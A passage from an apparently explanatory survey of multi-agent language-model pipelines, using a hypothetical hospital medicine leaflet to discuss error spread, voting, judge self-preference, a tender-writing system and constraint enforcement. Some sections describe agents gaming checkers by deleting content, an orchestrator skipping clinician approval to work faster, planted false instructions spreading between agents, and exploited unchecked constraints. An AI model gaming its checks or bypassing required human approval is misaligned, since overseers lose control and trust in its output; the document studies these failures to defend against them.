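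The results still support checking early. The program caught 75.4% of the errors at the first handoff, 51.7% at the second and 10.7% at the third. All three checks together caught 76.9%, so the later ones found few errors that the first had missed. If their misses had been independent, all three would have missed only 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6% of the errors, but they missed 23.1%. A program that cannot match an unusual number format at one handoff will probably fail to match it at the next.

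The next agent did not always correct an error it caught. In 87 of 266 interventions, it left out the wrong figure without supplying the right one. For the leaflet, a program, rather than an agent, could insert the dose from the label.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show that flagging an error does little if no action follows. They placed a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's standing instructions and ran six common multi-agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in set-ups with a reviewer. This is a harsh test, since agents are supposed to trust their standing instructions, but it shows that calling an agent a reviewer does not in itself stop errors from spreading.

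The researchers then added a layer that split messages into separate claims, checked them, and returned false ones for rewriting. Across its three modes, the layer kept the planted error out of the final output in an average of 89% to 94% of runs. When they kept the detection but removed the blocking and rewriting, the error stayed out in 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no protection. The detection-only version used nearly five times as many tokens as the unprotected system.

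When a reviewer flags a problem, a gentler response is to send specific advice to the agent responsible. Osuji, Timoney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multi-Agents the new Pipeline Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems?*, used this approach in a system that turns short lists of facts into prose. One agent orders the facts, another divides them into sentences and paragraphs, and a third writes the text. After each stage, reviewers called guardrails either accept the output or explain what is wrong with it. The orchestrator adds the explanation to the agent's next prompt, and each stage gets at most three attempts.

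All the agents used GPT-4.1. The comparison system gave the same model a single prompt with five examples. Three of the researchers gave a score out of 7 to each of 100 texts from each system, without knowing which system had written them.

| Quality | Agents with guardrails | One prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 6.96 | 6.94 |
| Grammar | 6.98 | 6.99 |
| Nothing added | 6.97 | 6.98 |
| Nothing omitted | 6.98 | 6.97 |

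The ratings were effectively equal, and the single prompt did slightly better on most automatic measures of similarity to human-written texts. Both systems scored so close to the maximum that the guardrails had almost nothing to fix. The test used a well-known dataset that GPT-4.1 may have seen in training, and the texts expressed only two to seven facts each. The result is good evidence that the extra agents and guardrails are unnecessary for easy texts, but it is little evidence about documents with many interacting requirements. Osuji and colleagues also did not run their agents without the guardrails, so they cannot show what the feedback contributed.

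### Voting and the independence it assumes

Another approach is to run the same small task several times and take the majority answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Lyzr that breaks a job into small steps and has five agents do each step, preferably on different models. A program groups answers that mean the same thing, and the system uses the answer from the largest group. If the vote is close, the system adds more agents, up to 13.

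If n agents (an odd number) each make an error with probability p, independently, the probability that a majority are wrong is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from n. Five agents with a 5% error rate would produce a wrong majority 0.116% of the time. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million steps with 13 agents, which is the "Six Sigma" standard from manufacturing. They state in their appendix that the error rates follow from this formula, so they are predictions more than measurements. For 13 agents, however, the formula gives about one error per million.

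Everything depends on independence. Patel and colleagues estimate a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, and they give a formula for correlated errors:

P ≤ (1 − ρ) × P(independent) + ρ × p

With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the last term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. That is more than a thousand times the reported rate, and adding agents would not reduce it. Voting could still improve greatly on a single agent, which would make 50,000 errors per million.

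Measured correlations are often much higher than 0.08. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. The answers of 100 people per item provided the standard. The average correlation between the models' errors on the main dataset was 0.391, which allows an estimate of how many independent votes the panel was worth:

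effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time. Many of the items are ambiguous, so some of these "errors" are reasonable disagreements with the majority of people. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a panel of models also did poorly on questions of law, and that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

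| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main dataset | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second dataset | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Comparing a panel with the best model somewhat favours that model, because nobody knows in advance which one it will be. Kohli notes that earlier work found panels better than the average judge. A hospital with no test data of its own could therefore be safer using a panel than picking a model at random. If it had a few dozen leaflets that pharmacists had already checked, it could use them to look for the best model instead.

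Using the strongest models from different companies does not prevent shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues confirm the concern about accurate models, but in their tests, errors were about as correlated between providers as within one.

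More independent votes help only if the additional voters are accurate enough. Adding weaker open models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate.

Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions, and found that both tended to err in the same places. Giving reviewers different information is a more promising way to make their judgments independent. For example, one reviewer could have the label and another the list of forbidden medicine names.

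### Do models favour their own writing?

If the editor and the checker run on the same model, the checker may rate the editor's text too highly, a bias called self-preference. In 2024, Wataoka and colleagues attributed this bias to familiarity, because judge models preferred text with lower perplexity, meaning text that a model can predict more easily. If they are right, the checker may favour any text that reads like its own, whoever wrote it.

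Later work questioned how much of this self-preference is bias. A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. It may also misjudge answers to a hard question because the same difficulty led it to write a bad one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated experiments from four influential papers, controlling for the model's uncertainty on hard questions. This uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews the debate and concludes that most of the reported effect may come from such measurement problems, while the cause of the rest is still disputed.

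Pombal and colleagues provide the best evidence that models favour their own outputs when judging. They took outputs that had failed an objective test and compared how often a judge passed its own with how often it passed those of unrelated models. On coding tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed outputs. On simple instructions, such as a ban on commas, 11 of the 12 judges favoured their own outputs, but the effect was statistically significant for only two. Task difficulty could still explain part of the coding result, although the researchers report that the preference persisted when they controlled for it.

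They also tested medical conversations with criteria that doctors or other people had to interpret. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication, emergency referrals and things an answer should avoid than for criteria about accuracy. The leaflet has three bans and a list of signs that need urgent care, so it contains several of the types of criteria that showed stronger self-preference. The medical result is less certain than the others because a vote among five models served as the correct answer.

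The cause matters less to the hospital, because the checker will miss some of the editor's mistakes whether it favours the editor's style or shares its misunderstandings. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that including good judges mattered more than including many families. A capable model different from the editor's is therefore a sensible checker, as long as the hospital does not treat its approval as independent proof.

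### Confident authors

A reviewer might also defer to the author because the author sounds certain. Some evidence suggests this, but it is mostly indirect. Xie and colleagues found that false claims spread more readily when their wording appealed to authority. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, a correct minority was more likely to lose than to win, which could reflect deference as well as poor arguments.

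*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that model judges' ratings of another model's behaviour tended to agree with that model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. The agreement may come from a bias that models share rather than from deference to the model being rated. The judges were also easily influenced by length. Their ratings of wordiness correlated at 0.87 with actual response length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

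However, Jamshidi and colleagues' agents corrected or weakened more than half of the tracked claims, so models do not accept everything an earlier agent wrote. No study here tests the effect of confident wording alone by giving reviewers the same error in both cautious and certain language.

An easy precaution is to give the checker the leaflet, the label and the constraints, but not the editor's explanation of why the text is correct. CoWriter's Reviewer similarly has no access to the chat. However, the checker may then flag a deliberate decision as an error, for example when the clinician has already approved an exception to constraint 10.

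### Writing for the checker

An author can also respond to feedback with changes that satisfy the reviewer but make the document worse. If the checker repeatedly objects that the sentence about Zelmorin's benefits goes beyond the label, the editor could delete the sentence. The leaflet would then pass constraint 8 but no longer tell patients what the tablet does. An editing pass in the tender-writing system deleted evidence from its bids, and a checker that only looked for unsupported claims would not have flagged the deletion.

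Singh and Pawar's quality scores show how a poor checker could encourage this. A judge without access to the filings gave reports checked at every handoff 3.93 and reports checked at the end 4.44, although far more of the reports checked at every handoff were free of planted errors. A fluent report built on an invented figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap in it. Training or repeatedly revising a writer to raise that score would do little to favor the correct figure. Much of the difference between the two scores may be noise, though, because the reports checked at the end scored 0.28 points higher than the unchecked ones even though the final check corrected nothing.

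This is evidence of a bad incentive, but it doesn't show that writers respond to it. Zhang and colleagues came closer to showing that when they turned a scoring model's criticisms into permanent writing rules and the same model's average score rose. Without independent readers, though, we can't tell whether the articles got better or only became better suited to the scoring model. Osuji and colleagues' results are slight evidence against the worry, since their human raters saw no loss of quality after up to three rounds of feedback per stage. But their texts were short, and a reader could easily tell if a fact was missing.

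The risk should grow with the number of revisions and shrink if the checker tests for what must be present as well as what must be absent. Besides banning unapproved claims, the hospital could require the leaflet to state the approved benefit. It could also withhold some criteria from the editor and apply them only to the finished leaflet, so that a text written to satisfy the visible checks would still have to pass others.

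## What happened when such a pipeline wrote real tender documents?

The editing pass that deleted evidence from its bids was part of a system in commercial use. Yu, Mathew and Wang of ML Research Labs in Canberra describe the system in *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (August 2026), using four public-sector tenders in Australia and New Zealand. ML Research Labs also funded the study, so this is a developer's account of its own system. The study is still unusually informative because the organisation had human-written bids for the same contracts.

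The bidder on a tender has to type its answers into the buyer's files, meet obligations scattered over several documents, and keep the buyer's wording, because an evaluator may not recognise a paraphrased requirement. Rules about where the data could go excluded the leading commercial models, so the system runs on servers in Australia, using an open-weight model with fewer than 200 billion parameters and no reasoning mode.

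### How the system keeps the buyer's words

The pipeline's six stages contain 43 roles that each answer in a single call and one drafter that works over several turns. At three points, a person can correct the stored results before the next stage uses them. This lets them fix a misread question once, before any answers depend on it.

A program splits every file into elements, such as paragraphs and table cells, and gives each one an identifier. Models then classify each element, for example as a question or an instruction. The program copies the text of each requirement from the original file, so no model can paraphrase it. A requirement can still go missing if a model fails to classify it as one.

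A model finds the boxes the bidder must fill in by copying a stretch of the form and adding a marker in each box. The program compares the copy with the original, which also reveals any text the model dropped. With stretches of 23,500 characters, the model found 30 of the 32 boxes in one document and missed two just past the middle of a stretch. With 8,000 characters, it found all 32 in less than a fifth of the time. Finding the questions works better with longer stretches, because an obligation stated two questions away may also apply.

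The drafter then handles each section of the bid as one conversation, taking its questions in order. Every answer goes through four turns:

1. In the plan turn, the model answers seven questions about the task. One asks what the requirement demands that the model would not do by habit, such as following a page limit or a set order.
2. In the draft turn, it writes the answer, with the closest matching answer from a past bid as an example if there is one.
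3. In the compliance turn, it checks the answer against the tender's exact requirements.
4. In the quality turn, it may add, reframe or flag material, but it may not delete anything.

The first version of the quality turn could delete claims that looked unsubstantiated. In one bid, it cut 40% to 75% of the strongest evidence. For example, the model treated a measured result as an unsupported generality because it mentioned no technical standard or system design. After that bid, the quality turn was no longer allowed to delete claims, and the program now reports any turn that shortens an answer by more than 15%.

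A complete ban on deleting would suit the hospital's leaflet less well than it suits a bid, because an editor with a 600-word limit has to cut something. The 15% alarm would be easier to apply to the leaflet.

### Against a bid that people had written

For one of the tenders, people had written and submitted a bid before the system existed. The system never saw that bid and had no past answer to imitate on this tender. Yu and colleagues divided the human bid into 55 sections and had a language model compare each with what the system had written on the same subject. They told the judging model to score merit rather than similarity.

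| Verdict on the system's answer | Sections |
|---|---|
| Better | 4 |
| As good | 36 |
| Weaker | 15 |
| Missing | 0 |

The system was at least as good on 40 of 55 sections (73%). The judge flagged only one unsupported claim: the system had inferred that a product offered multi-factor authentication from a passage that described only single sign-on.

The 15 weaker sections had 70 specific gaps in total, and the researchers looked for the cause of each one. A program checked which names in each gap appeared in the system's source material, and a model then sorted the gaps. In 48 cases (68%), the system had never received the information. Another 7 gaps were optional detail. Only the remaining 15 involved information the system had but did not use, and these affected six sections. If the other nine weaker sections count as successes, the score rises to 49 of 55, or 89%.

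The lower figure is the better guide to the finished bid, because a bid without its subcontractors' business numbers is incomplete, whatever the reason. The higher figure estimates how well the system wrote with the information available to it, so it depends on what counts as available. The researchers included only as much of each reference document as the system's length limits allowed, so some of the missing facts may have been in the organisation's files. If they were, their absence from the bid would be a fault in the pipeline's design.

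An old human document can be a poor standard for judging a new one. The judge marked the system down for leaving out subcontractors that the human bid had listed, but this was not a fault, because the organisation had since stopped naming one of them and a standing rule forbade the system to name it.

The larger problem is that models from one family wrote the answers, judged them and decided which gaps were excusable, and no human scored the comparison blind. The system's formatting may also have swayed the judge. Nobody judged the human answers against the system's, so the study can't show how often the human bid lacked something useful. The result is decent evidence that the system covered the relevant material, and weaker evidence that its answers were as persuasive as the human ones.

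The finding about missing information is probably the most useful one for the hospital. Suppose the pharmacist knows that patients tend to confuse the 5 mg and 10 mg tablets because the boxes look alike. If that fact is not in the brief or on the label, better handoffs and a stricter checker will not get it into the leaflet.

### How much of a draft survived

On another tender, a person wrote the final bid from the system's draft. The bid therefore can't serve as an independent standard for judging the draft, but it shows how much of the draft the person kept. Yu and colleagues measured this by counting ten-word sequences that appeared in both texts. Excluding the buyer's form, which both documents contained, 20.5% of the person's answer text came from the draft. An earlier comparison of the whole documents gave an overlap of 38.8%, but much of that was the form.

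The organisation kept only 7.9% of the system's text in the answers it submitted. Comparing this with the previous percentage suggests that the draft was about two and a half times as long as the submitted answers. The median drafted answer kept 1.2% of its wording, and none kept more than half. The editor kept the largest share of the wording in technical descriptions and none in the pricing answers, where the system is meant to leave a placeholder for a human decision.

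This measure misses ideas that the editor kept but reworded, and it reflects the habits of a single editor. The researchers also did not record whether the draft saved time.

A second company's experience sounds much more favourable. *W-RAG* (Dhulipala, Ombase and colleagues, 2026) describes a drafting tool that about 15 staff used to bid for US government contracts. The users said that 90% to 100% of an early draft was often acceptable as a starting point, and that the tool saved each team roughly 12 to 18 hours a week. Both figures are users' estimates rather than measurements, and text that is acceptable as a starting point may not remain in the final version. As at the first company, users found the tool most helpful for technical and other reusable material, and had to do much of the work themselves on executive summaries, staffing plans and the reasons to choose their company.

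### Markup for reading, prose for instructions

The tender system gives its models documents as markup, with tags that show what each piece of text is and what it belongs to. Nested tags keep a form's question together with its instruction and answer box, which flat text can separate. Yu and colleagues report large gains on tasks that involve reading.

| Reading task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
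| Colleagues' margin notes matched to a question | 61% | 97.8% |
| Answer cells found in one spreadsheet, over three runs | 404, 280, 340 | 310, 310, 310 |
| Fewest question-and-answer pairs recovered from past bids | 3 | 47 |

People often write a margin note beside a neighbouring cell instead of the question itself. The old method required an exact match, so it lost 90 of 228 notes without warning. One of the lost notes contained a binding requirement, which appeared in none of 253 drafted answers. With the new method, the requirement appeared in 24.

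However, markup was only part of these changes. For the notes, the researchers replaced exact matching with a model's judgement. For the spreadsheet, they added a calculation of where the answer cells should be and a second model call to check the first. The system did improve, but the gains don't show how much the tags contributed.

The researchers then tried markup on the instructions for each bid, a file of notes on how to position the offer, which product to propose and what to override. They converted this file from prose to nested XML and kept everything else the same. The judge found that 23 of 31 answers properly addressed the question when the notes were in prose, but only 15 did when they were in XML. The average share of an answer that merely restated the requirement rose from 17.6% to 25.0%.

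Openings such as "The department requires a system that..." more than doubled. Yu and colleagues suggest that the XML version made the buyer too prominent, because it put a tag for the buyer at the top of the most important notes. This is plausible, but they did not test it by, for example, moving the tag to the end. The drop itself could also be due to chance. If the format made no difference, a gap of at least eight answers would arise about 7% of the time, according to a standard test that treats the two sets of answers as independent.

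Other studies have mostly found that the format of instructions matters little. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) tested models on programming tasks, with the rules written either as compact tags or as prose. Across 11 models and more than 830 calls, the format had no detectable effect on whether the code followed the rules.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on writing essays, a task closer to the tender system's. The models received between 10 and 160 rules as plain text, prose, a table or Markdown, a light markup for headings and lists. No format was consistently best. One Qwen model did slightly better with plain text, and with 40 rules, Gemini Flash's compliance rate was 18 percentage points lower for prose than for plain text. The number of rules mattered far more than their format. Sonnet 5 satisfied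 every rule in 94% of essays with ten rules, 75% with 20 and none with 80.

Eliav did not test XML. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) compared XML with prose instructions and found almost no difference, but the models in that study rated texts instead of writing them.

Eliav's results also complicate the claim about reading. Models had to look up facts in an invented reference book, and every format worked almost perfectly up to 64,000 tokens. In longer texts, the best format depended on the model. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku recalled 38% of facts from plain text and at least 82% from the other formats. But at 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 did best with plain text. Tags probably help more with a form, where the layout shows which box answers which question, than with a list of separate facts.

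Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends XML tags for keeping instructions, background and examples apart. This need not conflict with the tender result, since wrapping a block of prose in a tag is different from splitting it into tagged fields. The tender system's drafts had copied illustrative text word for word in 13 places, and the copying stopped when the researchers wrapped that text in a tag that identified it as an example to imitate. The hospital could safely wrap its brief in a tag too, and leave the sentences inside unchanged.

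### Does naming a mistake invite it?

Many of the system's answers began by repeating the requirement. Yu and colleagues first had the model check its opening sentence by deleting everything that came from the requirement and rewriting the sentence if nothing specific was left. Two common forms of the mistake, which had each appeared in about a quarter of answers, almost vanished. On one tender, the number of answers that the judge accepted rose from 5 to 27 out of 40.

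The final prompt also described the mistakes that remained and gave examples of them. Afterwards, 26 faulty openings survived.

| Form of the opening | Surviving faults |
|---|---|
| A passive built around a noun, such as "Provision of training is required" | 14 |
| The buyer as the subject, such as "The department requires training" | 11 |
| The product's name first | 1 |
| "Must" or "shall" | 0 |

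The paper's evidence does not support its conclusion that naming a forbidden construction concentrates the errors in it. The text says that the prompt named the first two forms, but the researchers named those because they were the ones still occurring, so the surviving errors would cluster there even if naming had no effect. The researchers had no version of the prompt without the names for comparison. The paper's table also lists the last two forms as named, and those had almost disappeared.

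Two other episodes fit the researchers' explanation better. When they tried to ban an adjective, its count rose from 11 to 18 to 29 over successive attempts. They also told the model to remove a product from the bid, in a note that named the product five times. The answers then included denials such as "without requiring" that product, which raised a question the buyer had never asked. Neither episode was a controlled test, since the researchers were changing the system throughout.

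Controlled tests suggest that naming a forbidden word usually makes a model less likely to use it, but can have the opposite effect. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for one-word answers while forbidding the obvious one. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word was unlikely without the ban, and in 44% when it was very likely. In 27% of the prompts where the ban failed, it had made the word more probable. In most of the others, it had lowered the probability, but not by enough.

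Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two small open models play Italian-language Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. The models followed the rules in 25% to 34% of descriptions when the prompt omitted the forbidden words, and in 72% to 97% when it listed them. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, added a ban on long dashes to a prompt that already forbade other formatting. The ban roughly halved the number of long dashes in GPT-4.1's output and eliminated them from that of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had used very few under the first prompt.

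Banning particular words may not change the habit that produces them. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, studied a chat companion whose prompt banned nine poetic expressions. These appeared in about 1% of its messages, compared with 17.4% of the entries in a private journal that the ban did not cover. But the companion still used other words about sounds and sensations at about twice its users' rate. Similarly, in one run of the tender system, almost none of the known faulty openings appeared, but the judge accepted only 14 of 40 answers because the model repeated the requirement in other ways.

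Tang's study offers another reason some faults persist. The models followed ordinary coding rules more than 99% of the time, but between 10% and 100% of the time they broke rules that went against their usual way of working. Models have a strong habit of opening an answer by restating the question, so they may keep doing it despite an instruction, even one that names the habit.

For the leaflet, the hospital can therefore keep "zelmoride" in its glossary and rely on the program to find any lapse. The ban on mentioning other migraine medicines is riskier, because showing the writers a list of them could lead to a sentence such as "Zelmorin is not a triptan". It would make sense to keep that list for the checking program and tell the writers to describe only Zelmorin. Anthropic's *claude 4 best practices* similarly advises telling a model what to do instead of what not to do.

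### Two more answer boxes, 17 fewer questions

Yu and colleagues ran the whole pipeline on the same file twice, four days apart. The first run found 54 answer boxes and 68 questions, while the second found 56 boxes but only 51 questions.

They trace the difference to how the system divides the form. One model first marks the answer boxes, and each mark adds a few characters. A program then splits the text into windows of a certain length, and another model looks for questions in each window. Two extra marks therefore moved the window boundaries. The second window covered elements 104 to 273 in the first run and 107 to 275 in the second, so the model saw a different stretch of text in that window.

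No agent had stated anything false, so a fact-checker would have found nothing to correct. The same problem could occur in any pipeline that divides text by length after a model has annotated it. If the hospital's system split a long label this way, one extra mark could push a warning's exception into the next window. Splitting the unmarked text first and adding the marks afterwards would fix this, but the researchers had not yet done so.

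The moved boundaries may not account for all 17 questions. The model that extracts questions would probably give slightly different output even on identical windows, and the researchers did not run it again with the boundaries fixed. They also don't report how many of the missing questions had merely merged with others.

### What compaction dropped

The drafter's conversations grew quickly because every call had to include the whole history. In one section with six questions, the last call contained about 355,000 characters, and 73% of them were plans and compliance checks for other questions. The researchers had the program keep only the text and final answer of each finished question. Over eleven sections, this cut the text sent by 79%.

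This compaction followed a fixed rule, unlike the model-written summaries discussed earlier, so it lost the same kinds of material every time. It removed anything attached to an individual question once that question was finished. In 22 saved conversations, none of the retained turns still had the example from a past bid or the list of facts about the company's capabilities. The main reference material survived only because the program attached it again each time.

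A hospital using this design would have to put a new rule for the whole document, such as the clinician's ban on the word "cure", in the reference material. If the ban arrived with the question about what Zelmorin is for, the drafter would follow it in that answer but might not see it again when writing about side effects.

### Would a stronger model need the four turns?

Yu and colleagues predict that their scaffolding would make the answers worse if a leading model replaced the current one. They base this on *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025), which compared a prompt full of strict rules with a simple request to think step by step on school maths problems. With GPT-4o, the strict prompt scored 97% and the simple request 93%. With GPT-5, the simple request did better, scoring 96.4% to the strict prompt's 94.0%. According to Khan, the rules stopped the weaker model from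 making unwarranted assumptions but made the stronger one too literal.

That is weak evidence for a prediction about bids. The GPT-4o result comes from 100 problems, so the advantage was four answers, and a maths problem contains everything needed to solve it. A stronger model might well need less help with its opening sentences, but it would still need the buyer's exact wording and the subcontractors' business numbers, which it could not supply from memory. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested the prediction, which would only require running the same tender on a stronger model with and without the extra turns.

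## How can constraints be kept as a record that every stage must obey?

The tender system's program copied the buyer's requirements word for word, so no model could paraphrase them. A constraint record applies the same method to a whole pipeline. A program stores the constraints outside the conversation between agents, gives them to each stage, and checks that stage's work before it moves on. An agent may still misread a constraint, but it cannot drop or reword the constraint for later agents.

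### Four entries for the leaflet

This is how the record could look for four of the leaflet's twelve constraints.

| Field | C1 | C4 | C8 | C12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Give the dose exactly: 5 mg once a day for seven days, then 10 mg once a day | Stay within 600 words | Make no claim that goes beyond the approved label | Obtain a clinician's approval before release |
| Scope | Every passage about the dose | The joined leaflet | Every statement about Zelmorin | Every release, including translations |
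| Priority | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Check | A program compares the doses with this entry | A program counts the words | A model compares claims with the label, and the pharmacist decides close cases | The release program looks for approval of this exact text |
| Owner | Pharmacist | Pharmacist | Pharmacist | Clinician |

A constraint with priority 1 overrides one with priority 2. Only the owner can change an entry, and each change raises the entry's version number. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a similar restriction in a system for mathematical research. The system keeps a list of tasks with an identifier, owner and status for each. Only the orchestrator can write to this list, so the other agents can't record progress they haven't made.

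### The dose changes halfway through

The planner receives all four entries and allots the three sections 150, 200 and 250 words. The researcher finds the dose on the label, and the program stores that passage as evidence for C1. Each writer then receives C1, C8 and its share of C4. The release program holds C12, which no writer needs for drafting.

While the editor is joining the sections, the regulator revises the label so that patients take 5 mg for fourteen days instead of seven. The pharmacist updates C1 to version 2. The editor's draft still carries version 1, so the program refuses the handoff and sends the draft back with the new wording.

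As with a patch, correcting only the dosing section could leave an outdated nausea warning in another section. But all three sections are marked with the old version number, so the program can require an agent to reread each one and check it against the new dose.

Suppose the corrected leaflet has 612 words. The checker returns it under C4, and the priorities stop the editor from shortening it by cutting part of the dose. The checker also finds a doubtful claim under C8 and sends it to the pharmacist. When the clinician approves the result, the program stores her approval with a fingerprint of the text, a short code that changes if the text does. If someone edits the leaflet afterwards, the release program waits for a new approval.

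The pharmacist could announce the new dose in a message, but the effect might fade. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a test called SEQUOR, in which models had to follow constraints over 50 turns of conversation. Replacing a constraint partway through restored compliance to its initial level, but compliance then declined faster than before.

### Requests and checks

A record has little effect if the pipeline only pastes it into prompts. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels of enforcement. A prompt-only constraint is a request to the model. With a code-checked constraint, a program tests the output and rejects or repairs a violation. With a capability-bound constraint, the agent has no means of breaking it. For C12, the three levels would be an instruction to wait for approval, a program that checks for the approval, and an editor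 with no access to the publishing system.

Weng and colleagues examined 496 call sites where 40 popular open-source systems, including STORM, call a model. For 67% of the constraints in the prompts, the program relied on the prompt alone to make the model comply. An agent that could not see the code then worked out which constraints each call needed, and the systems failed to meet 63% of them. Although 82% of the call sites had checks before and after the call, only 5.3% met all the expected constraints.

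The 63% figure depends on the requirements that a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, inferred for each call, although human reviewers checked its work. In the follow-up, which is firmer evidence, the researchers tried to exploit 60 weaknesses and succeeded with 38. A small code change that enforced the missing constraint stopped all 38 exploits.

### Five kinds of constraint drift

Li and colleagues introduced the term "constraint drift" in May 2026 and describe five ways a safety-critical rule can stop taking effect. Their examples come from coding agents, but each has a counterpart in the leaflet.

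| Mode | What goes wrong | In the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drift | A summary omits the rule or recalls it imprecisely | "No claim beyond the label" becomes "be accurate" |
| Authority drift | A permission widens as agents delegate work | The editor may correct grammar in the dosing section, and starts changing the schedule |
| Information-flow drift | Private content reaches a place it should not | The researcher puts a patient's name into a web search |
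| Accountability drift | The log contains an action but no evidence that it was allowed | The log shows a release without an approval of that text |
| Utility-induced drift | The system does better at its task by weakening the rule | The orchestrator skips the clinician because leaflets then come out faster |

The modes can overlap, and Li and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete. It is mainly useful for working out how to fix a fault. For example, a better summary would fix the first fault in the table but not the second, which requires narrowing the editor's permission.

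### Signed rules and checks before an action

Their proposed remedy, Constraint State Governance, turns each critical rule into a signed entry, which they call a token:

token = Sign(k, H(c), pred, scope, priority, ttl, v)

Here k is the identifier, c is the original wording and H(c) is its fingerprint. The term pred is a condition that a program can test, ttl is the expiry time and v is the version. The signature lets any stage confirm that the governing program issued the entry and that nobody has altered it since. A separate part of the system's state lists who may do what.

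When an agent proposes a critical action, such as publishing the leaflet, the program first works out the action's effects. It then makes these checks:

1. The agent is working from the current state of the rules.
2. It holds a valid permission that nobody has revoked.
3. The effects fall within that permission.
4. Any sensitive information may go where the action would send it.
5. The action satisfies the condition in every active rule.
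6. The agent has supplied the required evidence.

The program blocks the action if any check fails. It logs the decision either way and links each log entry to the previous one so that later tampering can be detected. For the leaflet, the first check catches the editor that still has the old dose, and the sixth catches a release without approval.

Li and colleagues show that every critical action that goes ahead has passed all the checks, provided that the program sees every such action and identifies its effects correctly, and that each condition expresses its rule. That last requirement is hard to meet in writing tasks. If the brief also asked for a reassuring tone, no program could test for it, and a list of approved phrases would be a poor substitute.

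Li and colleagues respond that only rules deciding whether a critical action may go ahead need a formal version, while others can stay as text or go to a human. The record could therefore pass on the requirement for a "reassuring" tone unchanged and name someone to judge whether the writing meets it. A program can check that this person has read the final version, though it can't measure the tone itself.

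Rules also conflict. Priorities resolve the conflict between the dose and the word limit, but the clinician has to resolve the one between constraint 10 and the advice about a swollen face. The pharmacist can then write her exception into a new version of constraint 10, so the next agent doesn't have to settle the question again.

### A replay and a live test

Li and colleagues tested a reduced version of their design on 4,979 recorded runs in healthcare, finance, law and business. This version checked only for forbidden disclosures and kept a log. The table shows the share of runs in which sensitive information leaked.

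| | Final output | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Either internal channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Filter on the final output | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Check on every transfer | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 4.6% |

With only the output filter, someone reading the final answers would have thought the problem was almost solved. But part of the improvement in the last row was guaranteed, because the program deleted forbidden content from old recordings. Since this was a replay rather than a live test, no agent had to continue its work without the deleted information.

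In a further experiment on the same recordings, the strictest deletion policy also removed all the information that the final answers were allowed to contain. A more selective policy kept all of that information and still held forbidden exposure to 1.7%.

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design live with simulated customers. A program kept a separate record of the facts the agent had looked up and showed it to the model at every turn. Before most actions that would change an account, the program also checked the action against coded rules, for example that a customer could only return an order that had arrived. None of this required extra model calls.

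With Kimi K2.5, the share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts rose from 24.6% to 41.2% for shop tasks and from 44% to 52% for airline tasks, but fell from 71.9% to 64.0% for telecom tasks. Two other models became more consistent on the telecom tasks but succeeded less often on average. Outdated entries may explain the decline, because the customer could also change things in those tasks, while the record changed only when the agent looked something up. A leaflet record would also become outdated if nobody told the pharmacist about the revised label.

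### Constraints that a model derives

A brief rarely lists every condition that matters. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model first derives constraints from the task, each containing one condition. The system then carries out a written plan step by step and tests each result against the relevant constraints.

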